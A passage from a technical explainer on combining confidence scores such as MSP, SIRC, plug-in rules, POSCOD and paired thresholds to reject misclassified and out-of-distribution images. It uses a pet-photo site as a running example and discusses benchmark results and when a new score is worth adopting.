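| Fox labelled "dog" | 0.95 | 60 | 5 | −0.19 | −0.68 | 0.58 |
| Animal that could be a cat or a rabbit | 0.55 | 100 | 0.1 | −0.47 | −0.46 | 0.46 |

For the fox, SIRC is $-0.05 \times (1 + e^{1}) = -0.19$, and the linear rule is $-(0.05 + 0.125 \times 5) = -0.68$. SIRC lowers the fox's score well below the clear cat's but still rejects the ambiguous animal first. The linear rule rejects the fox first, which is correct if the site's estimate of $g$ is accurate. SIRC would also reject the fox first if the fox's feature norm were 45 instead of 60, because the penalty grows exponentially as the norm falls.

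Narasimhan and colleagues object to SIRC because it multiplies its two parts, whereas the best rule adds them. The difference is largest for very confident predictions, where a linear rule can still reject a photo on $g$ alone. Under SIRC, if the fox had an MSP of 0.9997, even a feature norm of zero would give it a score of only −0.33, so the ambiguous animal would still be rejected first.

Xia and Bouganis avoid a linear rule because their second scores aren't density ratios. Suppose the site ranked photos by MSP plus 0.01 times the feature norm. A photo with an MSP of 0.6 and a norm of 115 would score 1.75, and one with an MSP of 0.8 and a norm of 90 would score 1.70. The linear rule reverses MSP's order even though both norms are ordinary for pet photos. SIRC scores the two photos −0.40 and −0.23, which keeps the order. An accurate density ratio causes far fewer such reversals, because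 it is close to zero for most ID photos and has little effect on their ranking. Whether a linear rule is the better choice therefore depends on the second score.

### The plug-in rule

Narasimhan and colleagues take the formula for the best rule and replace its unknown quantities with estimates. Their rule rejects an input when

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,\text{MSP} - \frac{c_{\text{out}}}{s} < 1-2c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}$$

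Here $s$ stands for the ID density divided by the OOD density, so $1/s$ estimates $g$. The constants are the same penalties as in the best rule. In the "black-box" version, $s$ can be any existing OOD score, and Narasimhan and colleagues use the same two scores as SIRC, the feature norm and Residual.

They tested it on ImageNet with the ResNet-101 from their comparison of MSP and energy. Again, half the images were OOD and OOD errors had a weight of 0.75. The table gives AURC as published at ICLR 2024.

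| OOD set | MSP | SIRC, Residual | Plug-in, Residual | Plug-in, feature norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 241 | 178 | 145 | 337 |
| Colorectal | 218 | 161 | 149 | 283 |
| LSUN | 234 | 198 | 170 | 257 |
| Places | 227 | 211 | 191 | 261 |
| iNaturalist | 195 | 175 | 162 | 219 |
| OpenImages-O | 203 | 201 | 215 | 222 |
| Texture | 220 | 219 | 252 | 270 |
| ImageNet-O | 325 | 327 | 378 | 333 |

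With Residual, the plug-in rule was the best of the four on five of the eight sets and worse than MSP on the other three. With the feature norm, it was worse than MSP on all eight. Narasimhan and colleagues attribute the weak results on the last three sets to the second scores, which detected those images poorly.

SIRC used the same Residual score and never did more than 2 points worse than MSP, but it gained less where Residual worked well. The two combinations had almost the same average over the eight sets, 208 for the plug-in rule and 209 for SIRC, compared with 233 for MSP. Site operators who don't know what people will upload might reasonably prefer SIRC, since its worst case is much milder.

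The plug-in rule did better on CIFAR-100, where the Residual version beat both MSP and SIRC on all five main OOD sets. On house numbers, its area was 205, against 258 for SIRC with Residual and 307 for MSP. But MSP was unusually weak on that classifier. In 2026, Li and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 comparison with a different network. On near-OOD images, the plug-in rule with Residual had an area of 199, the same as SIRC, against 203 for MSP. On ImageNet with the DeiT-B transformer, both combinations were slightly worse than MSP.

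The scale of the second score may explain some of the variation. The rule treats $s$ as a density ratio, but a feature norm is a sum of activations. For norms of 60 and 100, $1/s$ is 0.017 and 0.010. If the two terms have similar weights, that difference can only reorder photos whose MSPs differ by less than 0.01, so the rule ranks photos almost exactly as MSP does. Something like this probably happened in the CIFAR-100 test by Li and colleagues, where the plug-in rule with the feature norm matched MSP's area to within 0.03 points on both near-OOD and far-OOD images.

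### Learning the density ratio from unlabelled traffic

Franc and colleagues estimate $g$ itself. Their method, POSCOD, needs a set of known ID inputs and a set of unlabelled inputs from the running system.

Suppose the site has 10,000 known pet photos and 10,000 recent uploads, and 20% of the uploads are OOD. At any photo $x$, the density of uploads divided by the density of known pets is $0.8 + 0.2g$. The site can estimate this ratio by training a small classifier to tell uploads from known pets. If the ratio is 1.8 for a photo like the fox, then $g = (1.8 - 0.8)/0.2 = 5$.

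An ordinary logistic classifier is poorly suited to telling known pets from uploads, because it can output any probability up to 100%. Uploads include ordinary pets, so even a typical pet photo could have come from either set. With equal numbers of photos from each set, the probability that it came from the known pets can't exceed $1/1.8$, or 56%. Franc and colleagues add a parameter to the logistic formula that caps the output, and the fitted cap also gives an estimate of the OOD share. They then rank inputs by $r + \frac{a\,t}{1-a}\,g$, their best score when at least a share $t$ of ID inputs must be accepted, where $a$ is now the weight on OOD errors.

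The POSCOD experiments used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. One OOD set was SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 ImageNet-21K categories outside the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives the area under a risk curve, in percent, where lower is better. The curve plots risk against the share of ID images accepted, from 0 to 100%. Risk is the average of the error rate on accepted ID images and the share of OOD images accepted.

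| OOD set | MSP | SIRC, feature norm | SIRC, Residual | ASH | POSCOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 17.5 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 19.0 | 6.4 |
| NINCO | 13.6 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 7.4 |
| OpenImage-O | 11.1 | 11.0 | 10.6 | 8.9 | 6.5 |
| Textures | 12.2 | 11.9 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| iNaturalist | 9.4 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 7.0 | 4.2 |

POSCOD's area was less than half of MSP's on three of the five sets, including the difficult SSB-hard. However, POSCOD had a large advantage in data. For each OOD set, Franc and colleagues put half the images into its unlabelled training mixture and tested on the other half, while MSP and SIRC used no OOD images. Half the images in the mixture were OOD, a far larger share than many sites would have.

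Data explains only part of the difference. When Franc and colleagues gave SIRC the same learned ratio as its second score, its area on SSB-hard was 14.3, against 6.4 for the linear rule. The ratio on its own also had 14.3. But this gap reflects SIRC's default settings more than its shape. In a related test, they learned the ratio from images they had labelled as OOD, then searched for the best settings of each rule on the test data. SIRC improved from 13.2 to 6.6 and the linear rule from 6.1 to 5.9. On NINCO, SIRC with its best settings was marginally ahead. SIRC's formulas for $a$ and $b$ evidently suit feature norms much better than density ratios. A real site couldn't tune either rule on test data, so the linear rule's good default is a practical advantage.

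The linear rule loses that advantage with standard OOD scores. On SSB-hard, a linear combination of MSP and ASH had an area of 18.7, worse than MSP alone. SIRC with the feature norm did better than every linear combination of standard scores that Franc and colleagues report for that set.

Their test also doesn't show what happens when the OOD inputs change after training. Narasimhan and colleagues tested this kind of change on CIFAR-100, using a second version of the plug-in rule that also learns the ratio from unlabelled traffic. In the table, "same OOD" means the unlabelled data included images from the OOD set used in the test, and "OpenImages" means its OOD images came from a general photo collection instead.

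| OOD test set | MSP | Plug-in, Residual | Learned ratio, same OOD | Learned ratio, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 307 | 205 | 221 | 315 |
| LSUN | 323 | 240 | 209 | 267 |
| Texture | 344 | 264 | 218 | 292 |
| Places | 338 | 324 | 199 | 182 |

The ratio learned from OpenImages worked very well on photos of places but did worse than MSP on house numbers. The two learned versions also differ in how much of their unlabelled data was OOD, 10% in one and 90% in the other, so comparing their columns doesn't isolate the effect of the change. Still, a pet site that learned its ratio when people were uploading cars shouldn't rely on it to detect other OOD images, such as photos of hamsters.

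Learning from traffic also assumes that pets in the uploads look like the known pets. If the known photos came from a studio and the uploads come from phones, the small classifier will learn to recognise phone photos, and the site will reject ordinary pets. Taking the known photos from the site's own past uploads would reduce this problem.

*Know When to Abstain* avoids combining two scores. The site could have people mark the labels on a sample of uploads as right or wrong, then train a small classifier on those marks. The sample would have to include accepted photos, because the photos that the old rule rejected aren't typical of the rest.

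### Do two thresholds always win?

Li and colleagues keep the scores separate and set a threshold for each. This is easy to explain to an operator, and the scores don't have to be on comparable scales.

A pair of thresholds can't trade one kind of risk against the other, though. Suppose the site accepts photos with an MSP of at least 0.5 and a density ratio of at most 4. It accepts a photo with an MSP of 0.55 and a ratio of 3.5, which has a 71% chance of being bad, but rejects one with an MSP of 0.95 and a ratio of 4.5, which has a 55% chance. A straight boundary could accept the second photo and reject the first.

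Li and colleagues extend F1 and AURC to evaluate the two scores together. DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. DS-AURC is the area under the curve formed by the lowest selective risk that any pair achieves at each level of ID coverage. Li and colleagues prove that neither can be worse than the corresponding result for one score. If one threshold is so low that it rejects nothing, only the other score can cause a rejection. The possible pairs therefore include every single-score threshold, so the best pair must do at least as well as the best single threshold.

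That guarantee applies only to thresholds chosen on the test data, and it would hold even if the second score were random. Choosing thresholds this way can make a method look better than it is. When Li and colleagues used MSP for both scores, which adds no information, the area on CIFAR-100 with far-OOD images still fell from 368.1 to 367.6. The effect is small here, but a noisy second score gives the search more ways to lower the area by chance.

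Even with this help, using two thresholds improved F1 only slightly on near-OOD images. On CIFAR-100, the best F1 with any of the second scores was 67.7%, compared with 67.4% for MSP alone. On ImageNet with DeiT-B, it was 70.7% compared with 70.6%. The gain was larger for far-OOD images on CIFAR-100, where F1 rose from 57.0% to 59.2%.

The area improved more in some cases, such as on ImageNet, where adding Mahalanobis distance to MSP lowered it from 241 to 226 with near-OOD images and from 98 to 77 with far-OOD images. A second score can also be useful as a veto even if it ranks inputs poorly overall. On CIFAR-100 with far-OOD images, Gram, a score based on correlations between features, had the worst area of any single score, at 549, but had the best when combined with MSP, at 313.

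It is fairer to choose the thresholds on one dataset and test them on another. Li and colleagues included the pair in their experiment that took MSP and ReAct thresholds chosen on a CIFAR-10 mixture and applied them to an MNIST mixture. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Rule | Thresholds from the CIFAR-10 mixture | Best thresholds for the MNIST mixture |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| ReAct | 24.9% | 30.3% |
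| Both | 26.0% | 31.9% |

The pair still performed best, beating ReAct by 1.1 points. But using thresholds chosen on the old mixture made the pair 5.9 points worse than using the best thresholds for the new one, a loss much larger than the gain from adding the second score. The chosen MSP threshold was 0.93, while the best one for the new mixture was 0.37. The result is modest evidence that two thresholds can help on new data, but it doesn't show that they always do, because it covers only one pair of scores and one change of OOD data. The three rules may also have rejected different numbers of images.

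One of the appendix results looks wrong. By definition, swapping the two scores can't change DS-AURC, because an input must pass both thresholds either way. Yet using ViM for OOD inputs and MSP for ID errors gave a DS-AURC of 198 on near-OOD images, while the reverse gave 673, much worse than MSP alone. Li and colleagues conclude that ViM is unreliable for ranking ID inputs. A simpler explanation is that they searched for ID thresholds only between 0 and 1, the range their proof assumes, which suits MSP, while ViM scores can fall well outside it.

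### When the second score is uninformative

SIRC limits the harm done when its second score, $s$, is as high for OOD inputs as for familiar ones. As $s$ rises, the second bracket in the formula falls towards 1 but never below it, so a high $s$ can't make up for a low MSP. Residual makes this error on colonoscopy frames, but when Xia and Bouganis combined it with MSP through SIRC, the share of frames accepted rose only from 26.5% to 27.3%. The same error did far more harm in ViM, which adds Residual to energy linearly.

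SIRC has no such protection against a second score that is wrongly low. Suppose a new version of the site's app compresses photos so heavily that feature norms fall to 40. A clear cat photo with an MSP of 0.95 then gets a SIRC score of −1.05, which is lower than any photo with an ordinary norm could get. The site would therefore reject the cat photo even before a photo with an ordinary norm and equal probabilities for all three classes.

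With two thresholds, a useless second score wastes the rejections it makes. Suppose 70% of the photos the site rejects on its main score are bad, so that 1,000 rejections remove 700 bad photos. If a random second score makes 300 of those rejections instead, they remove only about 108 bad photos, while the main score's remaining 700 rejections remove 490. The selective risk rises from 32.2% to 33.4%. The site could avoid this by setting the second threshold low enough to reject nothing, but it would need labelled examples to find out that the second score doesn't help.

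A learned density ratio gets noisier as OOD inputs get rarer. The calculation divides by the OOD share, so an error of 0.1 in the estimated ratio of uploads to known pets becomes an error of 0.5 in $g$ when 20% of uploads are OOD, and an error of 5 when 2% are. An error of 5 could easily send a clear photo of a cat to a reviewer. A site with few OOD photos would need a much larger sample, or could give $g$ less weight than the formula does.

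### Tuning a combination to a fixed budget

SIRC is the easiest to tune because it produces one number per photo. The site can set the threshold using recent unlabelled uploads, as it would with MSP, and $a$ and $b$ stay the same at every budget.

The plug-in rule needs more work because its weights change with the budget. Narasimhan and colleagues start with $c_{\text{fn}}$, the weight on accepted OOD inputs, and the ID share $p$. For a penalty $\lambda$ per rejection, they set

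$$c_{\text{in}} = \lambda p, \qquad c_{\text{out}} = c_{\text{fn}} - \lambda(1-p)$$

and give $1 - \text{MSP}$ the weight $1 - c_{\text{fn}}$. The rule then rejects an input when $(1-c_{\text{fn}})(1-\text{MSP}) + c_{\text{out}}/s > c_{\text{in}}$. Searching for the best $\lambda$ within the budget is cheap, because the network has to process each photo only once. Anyone implementing the method should take these formulas from the derivation, since a later appendix on experimental settings prints $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ the wrong way round.

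In their experiments, they assume that $p$ is known, and they suggest estimating it from logged data. They also choose $\lambda$ using mixtures that contain the same kind of OOD images as the test data, so their areas may be somewhat better than those a site with changing traffic would get.

If every bad photo does the same harm, the site can skip the search over $\lambda$. It can put its estimates of $r$, $g$ and $p$ into the formula for $b$, the chance that a photo is bad, and reject the 10% of photos with the highest values. POSCOD provides estimates of both $g$ and the OOD share, but its published score is for a different limit, a minimum share of ID inputs accepted, and it leaves out a constant when computing $g$. With a 20% OOD share, this omission makes every photo's ratio 4 too high. In a linear score, the error only shifts the threshold. In the formula for $b$, it would raise the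 clear cat's chance of being bad from 7% to 53%, so the site has to subtract the excess before using the formula.

Two thresholds are the hardest to tune, because many pairs reject exactly 10% of photos. The site could reject 1,000 photos on MSP alone, 1,000 on the OOD score alone, or 600 on each with 200 in common. It can count how many photos each pair rejects using unlabelled traffic, but to learn how many of the rejected photos are bad, it would have to label a sample, which should also include accepted photos. With 1,000 labelled photos, a measured risk of 29% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so small differences between pairs could easily be due to chance.

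A simpler approach is to set the OOD threshold very low and use MSP for the rest of the budget. Suppose the site rejects any photo whose OOD score is below that of 99.9% of known pets. It will reject about 8 of the day's 8,000 pet photos, and nearly all the other photos it rejects this way will be OOD. If 200 photos fall below the threshold, the site also rejects the 800 photos with the lowest MSP among the rest. If more than 1,000 fall below it, the site rejects the 1,000 with the lowest OOD scores. This approach gives up some of the benefit of a good OOD score, but a useless OOD score wastes only about 10 rejections a day.

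## When a new score is justified

Researchers keep proposing confidence scores, usually with evidence that the new one has a higher AUROC for OOD detection. That alone doesn't tell the operators of the pet site whether to change their rule. They already have MSP, and perhaps a second score that catches the strangest photos. They should adopt a new score if it meets six conditions:

1. It lowers selective risk at a stated budget and OOD share.
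2. It adds information to MSP and to the best second score already available.
3. It helps with both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs, or its designers state which kind it is for.
4. Its gain exceeds the variation between training runs and between samples of reference data.
5. Its designers didn't tune it on the OOD data they used to test it.
6. The gain is worth the computing cost.

### Measuring the gain and the cost

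The budget and the OOD share have to be fixed because changing either can change which of two scores performs better. The test also has to include misclassified inputs, because a new score can detect more OOD photos but fewer misclassified pet photos.

Operators can compare two rules by labelling only the photos on which they disagree. If the old and new rules each reject 1,000 photos a day and 850 of those are the same, reviewers need to label only 300, the 150 that only the old rule rejects and the 150 that only the new one rejects. If 80 of the old rule's 150 photos are bad and 100 of the new rule's are, the new rule leaves 20 fewer bad photos on the site and lowers the selective risk by 0.2 percentage points. Chance would typically shift that daily difference by about 8 photos, so a week of such results would be convincing.

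The operators can also express a gain as reviewers' time. Suppose 70% of the photos the site rejects are bad, so that 1,000 rejections lower the selective risk to 32.2%. Lowering it by another percentage point with the old rule would take about 230 more rejections. At 20 seconds a photo, that is about an hour and a quarter of extra work each day. The operators can weigh that time against the cost of running a new score.

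Scores differ widely in how much computation and memory they need. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) proposes a score that needs two extra dot products per image and about 8 MB of stored numbers for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The paper puts a nearest-neighbour index over the full ImageNet training set at about 10 GB.

The condition about tuning exists because nobody knows in advance what people will upload. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) proposed training a method on ID images, setting its threshold with one set of outliers, and testing whether it detects a different set. They ran 308 combinations of datasets for each method and found that the usual test, which uses the same outliers for tuning and testing, can give overly optimistic results. They recommend outlier sets with no classes in common, since tuning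 on one set of animal photos and testing on another would hide much of the problem. They measured accuracy on an equal mix of ID images and outliers, which doesn't correspond to a rejection budget, but the same separation of data works with selective risk.

### Why the worst score can be a good second score

A second score only needs to catch bad inputs that MSP misses, so testing it alone can be misleading. Suppose a new score gives its lowest values to 300 screenshots of text, all of which MSP would accept, but ranks the site's other 1,700 OOD photos slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 40%. Its overall AUROC is then $0.15 \times 100 + 0.85 \times 40 = 49\%$, no better than chance. But if the site uses 300 rejections on the screenshots and 700 on the photos with the lowest MSP, it removes 790 bad photos, compared with 700 for MSP alone.

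Something similar may explain why Gram was the best partner for MSP on far-OOD images in the CIFAR-100 tests by Li and colleagues, even though it was the worst single score in those tests. At OOD detection alone, Gram's AUROC was 54% on near-OOD images and 71% on far-OOD images, compared with 81% and 79% for MSP. The table gives AURC, where lower is better, and each score in a pair has its own threshold.

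| Score | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 203 | 368 | 241 | 98 |
| Gram alone | 536 | 549 | 488 | 425 |
| MSP with Gram | 201 | 313 | 241 | 97 |
| MSP with ViM | 198 | 321 | 232 | 82 |

Gram's gain of 55 points on far-OOD images nearly disappears on near-OOD images, and on ImageNet with a different network it disappears for both kinds. A site that already uses ViM as its second score would gain only 8 points by replacing it with Gram. Li and colleagues didn't test MSP, ViM and Gram together, so their results don't show whether Gram adds information to the other two.

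They also chose the thresholds for each pair on the test images. Choosing them this way can't explain the whole far-OOD gain, because the same search gained only about 1 point on near-OOD images. But a site that has to set its thresholds in advance would probably gain less, as happened when Li and colleagues paired MSP with ReAct and took the thresholds from another mixture of images.

A site can check whether a new score adds information by comparing photos with nearly the same MSP. If it does, then among photos with an MSP between 0.90 and 0.95, those with a low new score should be bad more often than the rest. The operators can then repeat the comparison among photos that also have similar values of the existing second score. The square of MSP, which has exactly the same AUROC as MSP, would fail this check because it adds no information.

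### Better training as an alternative

A site that can retrain its classifier may gain more from retraining than from a new score. Li and colleagues propose a training recipe called SURE+, which supplements the training data with blends of two training images and with images mixed with pictures of textures. It also favours network weights that still work well after a small change, and averages the weights over the course of training.

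The next table compares SURE+ with standard training, first using MSP alone and then pairing MSP with the best of eight second scores for each column. The ImageNet network is a large transformer, not the network in the previous table. Figures are again AURC, and MSP's near-OOD AURC on CIFAR-100 is 202 instead of 203 because of the threshold search.

| Training and score | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
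|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, MSP alone | 202 | 368 | 168 | 48 |
| Standard, best second score | 197 | 313 | 146 | 39 |
| SURE+, MSP alone | 173 | 314 | 156 | 38 |
| SURE+, best second score | 169 | 253 | 145 | 32 |

On CIFAR-100 with near-OOD images, SURE+ saved 29 points and the best second score saved 5. With far-OOD images, each saved about 54 points, and using both saved 115. But on ImageNet with near-OOD images, the second score saved 22 points and SURE+ only 12. These comparisons favour the second scores, since Li and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test images and the table shows whichever of eight scores did best.

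Part of the gain from SURE+ comes from having fewer errors to reject, since it raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3% to 81.7%. One way to estimate that part is to calculate the area that a perfect ranking would have. Li and colleagues count coverage over ID inputs only. A perfect ranking would accept every correctly classified image first, then the misclassified ones, and never an OOD image. With accuracy $a$, its area is

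$$1000 \times (1 - a + a \log a)$$

The gap between the actual area and this one measures how well MSP ranks the images. The table includes SURE, the recipe that SURE+ builds on.

| Training | Accuracy | Near-OOD area, MSP | Area of a perfect ranking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.3% | 202 | 28 | 174 |
| SURE | 80.6% | 199 | 20 | 179 |
| SURE+ | 81.7% | 173 | 18 | 155 |

By this rough division, 10 of the 29 points come from higher accuracy and 19 from better ranking. Higher accuracy isn't enough by itself, since SURE gained more than 3 points of accuracy but lowered the area by only 3 points. SURE made MSP much better at ranking ID images, but MSP's AUROC for detecting far-OOD images fell from 79% to 74%. SURE+ improved MSP at both tasks.

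SURE+ trains on texture images, which raises a concern about tuning because one of the four far-OOD test sets also consists of textures. Adding these images was the last step in developing SURE+, and it lowered the far-OOD area from 368 to 314. Exposure to textures can't fully explain the improvement, because PixMix, an earlier method that mixes in the same kind of images, had a far-OOD area of 374 when used alone, slightly worse than standard training.

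Training with SURE+ takes roughly twice as long as ordinary training because it calculates the gradient twice at each step, but rejecting a photo afterwards takes no more computation than with plain MSP. A site that rents its classifier from another company may not be able to retrain it. Its only option is then a new score that works on a finished network, provided the company gives access to the logits or features.

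### When the gain is smaller than the noise

Results vary between training runs of the same network. In the tests by Li and colleagues, ReAct detected far-OOD images with an AUROC of 81.5% and MSP with 79.3%, averaged over three networks trained on CIFAR-100. Each average had a standard deviation of about 1 point. The gain of 2 points may still be reliable if both AUROCs rise and fall together from network to network, because the difference between them may then be steady.

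Suppose the selective risk at a 10% budget is 32%, 33% and 31% with the old score on three networks, and 31.5%, 32.4% and 30.6% with the new one. With each score, the risk varies by about 1 point either side of its average, but it is 0.4 to 0.6 points lower with the new score on every network. Researchers should therefore report the difference for each network, as well as the average and spread for each score.

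A feature-distance score also depends on its reference data, the training images used to compute class averages or find neighbours. In *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how much a score changes when these images are resampled. They kept the network fixed and used a simple score, the distance to the nearest class average plus a penalty for features unusually close to the average of all classes. They drew 200 new reference sets by sampling the original images with replacement, then computed the standard deviation of each test image's score, which they call the verdict instability.

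For images that the penalty doesn't affect, they derive a simple approximation:

$$\text{instability} \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of reference images in the nearest class, and the spread $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that class's features along the line from the class average to the test image. To check the formula, Lee and Kang computed the score for the same ImageNet classes with 400 reference images per class and then with 50. The formula predicts that instability rises by a factor of 2.83, and it typically rose by a factor of 2.73.

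If the pet site has 4,000 reference photos of cats and 100 of rabbits, and both classes are equally spread out, scores for rabbits will be about six times as unstable as those for cats. On CIFAR-100, average instability was 0.26 with 400 reference images per class and 0.91 with 25. This matters most near the threshold. For an image whose score is 0.5 away from the threshold, a new reference set would reverse the decision about 3% of the time with 400 images per class and 29% with 25.

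Lee and Kang also tested whether using common scores to reject inputs makes the remaining decisions more stable. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, MSP, energy and Mahalanobis distance all did worse than random rejection. With Mahalanobis distance, the remaining decisions were 3.9% less stable than after random rejection on CIFAR-100 and 13.1% less on a set of skin-lesion images. Far-OOD images tend to differ from a class in directions where the class's own images vary little. A new reference set therefore barely changes their distance, so rejecting them removes some of the most stable decisions.

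This isn't a reason for the pet site to stop rejecting those images, because it is right to reject a car photo that it would reject with any reference set. The score with the most stable decisions was also worse than random at finding ID errors. Its area on CIFAR-100 was 76, against 59 for random rejection and 19 for MSP (lower is better). Instability is more useful for judging how far to trust a comparison between scores. Researchers can redraw the reference images several times, recompute both scores, and check whether the new one has the lower selective risk each time.

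Lee and Kang resampled only their own simple detector and compared other scores with its instability, so their results don't show how much a nearest-neighbour score would change. Yang and colleagues provide some evidence by varying the size of the reference set. With a ViT-B and all the ImageNet training images, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 77.8% for OOD detection. It fell to 37.0% with a tenth of the images and was 44.8% with a hundredth. CORE changed by less than a point over the same range. A comparison that uses one small reference set can therefore understate how well a nearest-neighbour score can perform.

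### Three scores proposed in 2026

MahaVar, CORE and MM++ all improved OOD detection on average. MahaVar adds the variance of the class distances to Mahalanobis++, and MM++ adds features from an earlier layer.

CORE splits an image's feature vector into a part along the final-layer weights of the predicted class and a remainder. It compares the direction of the remainder with the average direction for training images of that class, and adds the result to the energy score. Suppose the "cat" weights lie along the first of three axes. Photos with features (5, 3, 4) and (5, 4, −3) get the same cat logit, and their remainders have the same length. If the remainders of training cats point along (0, 3, 4) on average, the first photo's remainder points in that direction and the second's is at a right angle to it.

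| Score | Compared with | Average AUROC, old and new | Tested on | A weak result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MahaVar | Mahalanobis++ | 87.8%, 88.6% | ImageNet, three networks | No gain on Textures |
| CORE | Energy | 80.6%, 84.9% | CIFAR-100 with two networks, ImageNet with three | 79.2% fell to 77.4% on CIFAR-10 images |
| MM++ | Mahalanobis++ | 89.8%, 92.2% | ImageNet, one network | 98.8% fell to 98.4% on iNaturalist |

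The averages in different rows come from different networks and OOD sets, so they don't show which score is best.

None of these results counts misclassified inputs as bad, so none of the three scores has met the condition of lowering selective risk at a stated budget.

MahaVar and CORE might also find ID errors. Kim and Yoon base their theory for MahaVar on an idealised network whose class averages are all equally far apart. In that network, an image halfway between two class averages has only about half the variance of an image at one of them, so the new term would make an ambiguous image easier to reject. CORE compares the remainder with the class the classifier chose, and a rabbit mislabelled as a cat may not match the usual direction for cats. These are reasons to run the test, but trained networks may not behave this way.

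CORE's two parts are weakly correlated enough for combining them to be useful. Their correlation was 0.30 in one test and 0.40 in another, and the combination beat each part alone on all five pairs of network and dataset. Yang and colleagues argue that the two parts fail almost independently because they come from perpendicular parts of the feature vector. This overstates the separation, because the remainder affects the logits of the other classes, and so the energy score, even though it doesn't affect the logit of the predicted class.

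Energy is also a weak starting point on some networks. Mahalanobis distance with normalised features averaged 83.6% in the same tests, so CORE led that existing score by 1.3 points instead of 4.3. The ImageNet figures use reference sets with about 1% of the training images. With the full training set, CORE still led by 1.6 points on the three ImageNet networks. Its lowest average on any of the five pairs was 80.8%, almost the same as the 80.9% for normalised Mahalanobis distance.

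The scores differ in how well they detect near-OOD images:

- **MahaVar** gained about 1.5 points on each of its two near-OOD sets for ImageNet, more than its average gain.
- **CORE** beat energy by 4.0 and 6.5 points on two near-OOD sets with a Swin-B network trained on ImageNet. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, it was worse than energy on both near-OOD sets.
- **MM++** gained 7.7 points on Textures but only about 1 point on average over the other four ImageNet test sets.

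In the ImageNet-LT experiments, MM++ beat Mahalanobis++ by 1.0 point on NINCO and 0.6 points on OpenImage-O, the two sets with new classes. Hossain and colleagues report a larger average gain of 3.7 points, but that average includes four sets of images that show known classes, such as corrupted versions of ImageNet photos.

X-Mahalanobis, an existing score that also uses several layers, had an average AUROC of 94.3% on ordinary ImageNet, higher than that of MM++. Unlike MM++, it requires fine-tuning the classifier. MM++ is therefore most useful to a site that can read the network's internal layers but can't change its weights.

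MahaVar has one setting, the weight on the variance. Kim and Yoon chose it using validation images from OpenImage-O, which is also one of their test sets. This overlap probably doesn't explain the gain, which was 0.5 points on OpenImage-O but more than 1 point on three of the other four sets. They also tried a ratio-based version with no weight to tune, and on a ResNet-50 it did slightly better than the tuned version.

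MahaVar adds almost no computation at a site that already runs Mahalanobis++, because the site has already computed all the class distances. Its average gain is small, at 0.9 points. All three networks showed a gain, but each ImageNet result comes from a single trained copy of the network, so it is unclear how much the gain would vary if the network were retrained.

### When a narrower purpose is enough

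Some new scores are worth using even if they don't improve joint rejection. If a score is meant as a separate alarm for unfamiliar inputs, testing the score on OOD detection alone is enough, though the conditions on variation, tuning and resource use still apply.

A better OOD detector is also valuable where MSP fails. In the CIFAR-100 experiments by Narasimhan and colleagues, MSP was sometimes no better than chance at detecting OOD images. Energy can also perform poorly. In the Swin-B tests by Yang and colleagues, its AUROC on ImageNet-O was 82.8%, compared with 92.6% for CORE and 93.4% for ViM. A site with similar traffic could gain a lot from CORE or ViM, even if these scores detect few ID errors. ImageNet-O is deliberately difficult, so operators should first check whether their own traffic contains many OOD photos that their current rule accepts.

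The decision can also change when some errors are more harmful than others. Suppose a clinic's classifier receives 10,000 scans, and 100 of them show a disease that wasn't in its training data. A new score rejects 30 more of those scans, but accepts 30 misdiagnosed scans of known diseases that the old score would have rejected. The share of accepted scans that are bad doesn't change. But if missing the unknown disease does ten times as much harm as misdiagnosing a known one, the new score is better. The clinic can account for this in the first condition by giving missed cases of the unknown disease a higher loss when it calculates selective risk.

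Nor should every published score have to meet all six conditions. Gram's results show that a score can fail on its own but become useful in a combination that nobody had tried when it was proposed. Researchers can publish such a score with a claim that matches their evidence, for example that it detects far-OOD images on one kind of network. To claim that it makes a classifier more reliable in use, they also need to test it on misclassified inputs.
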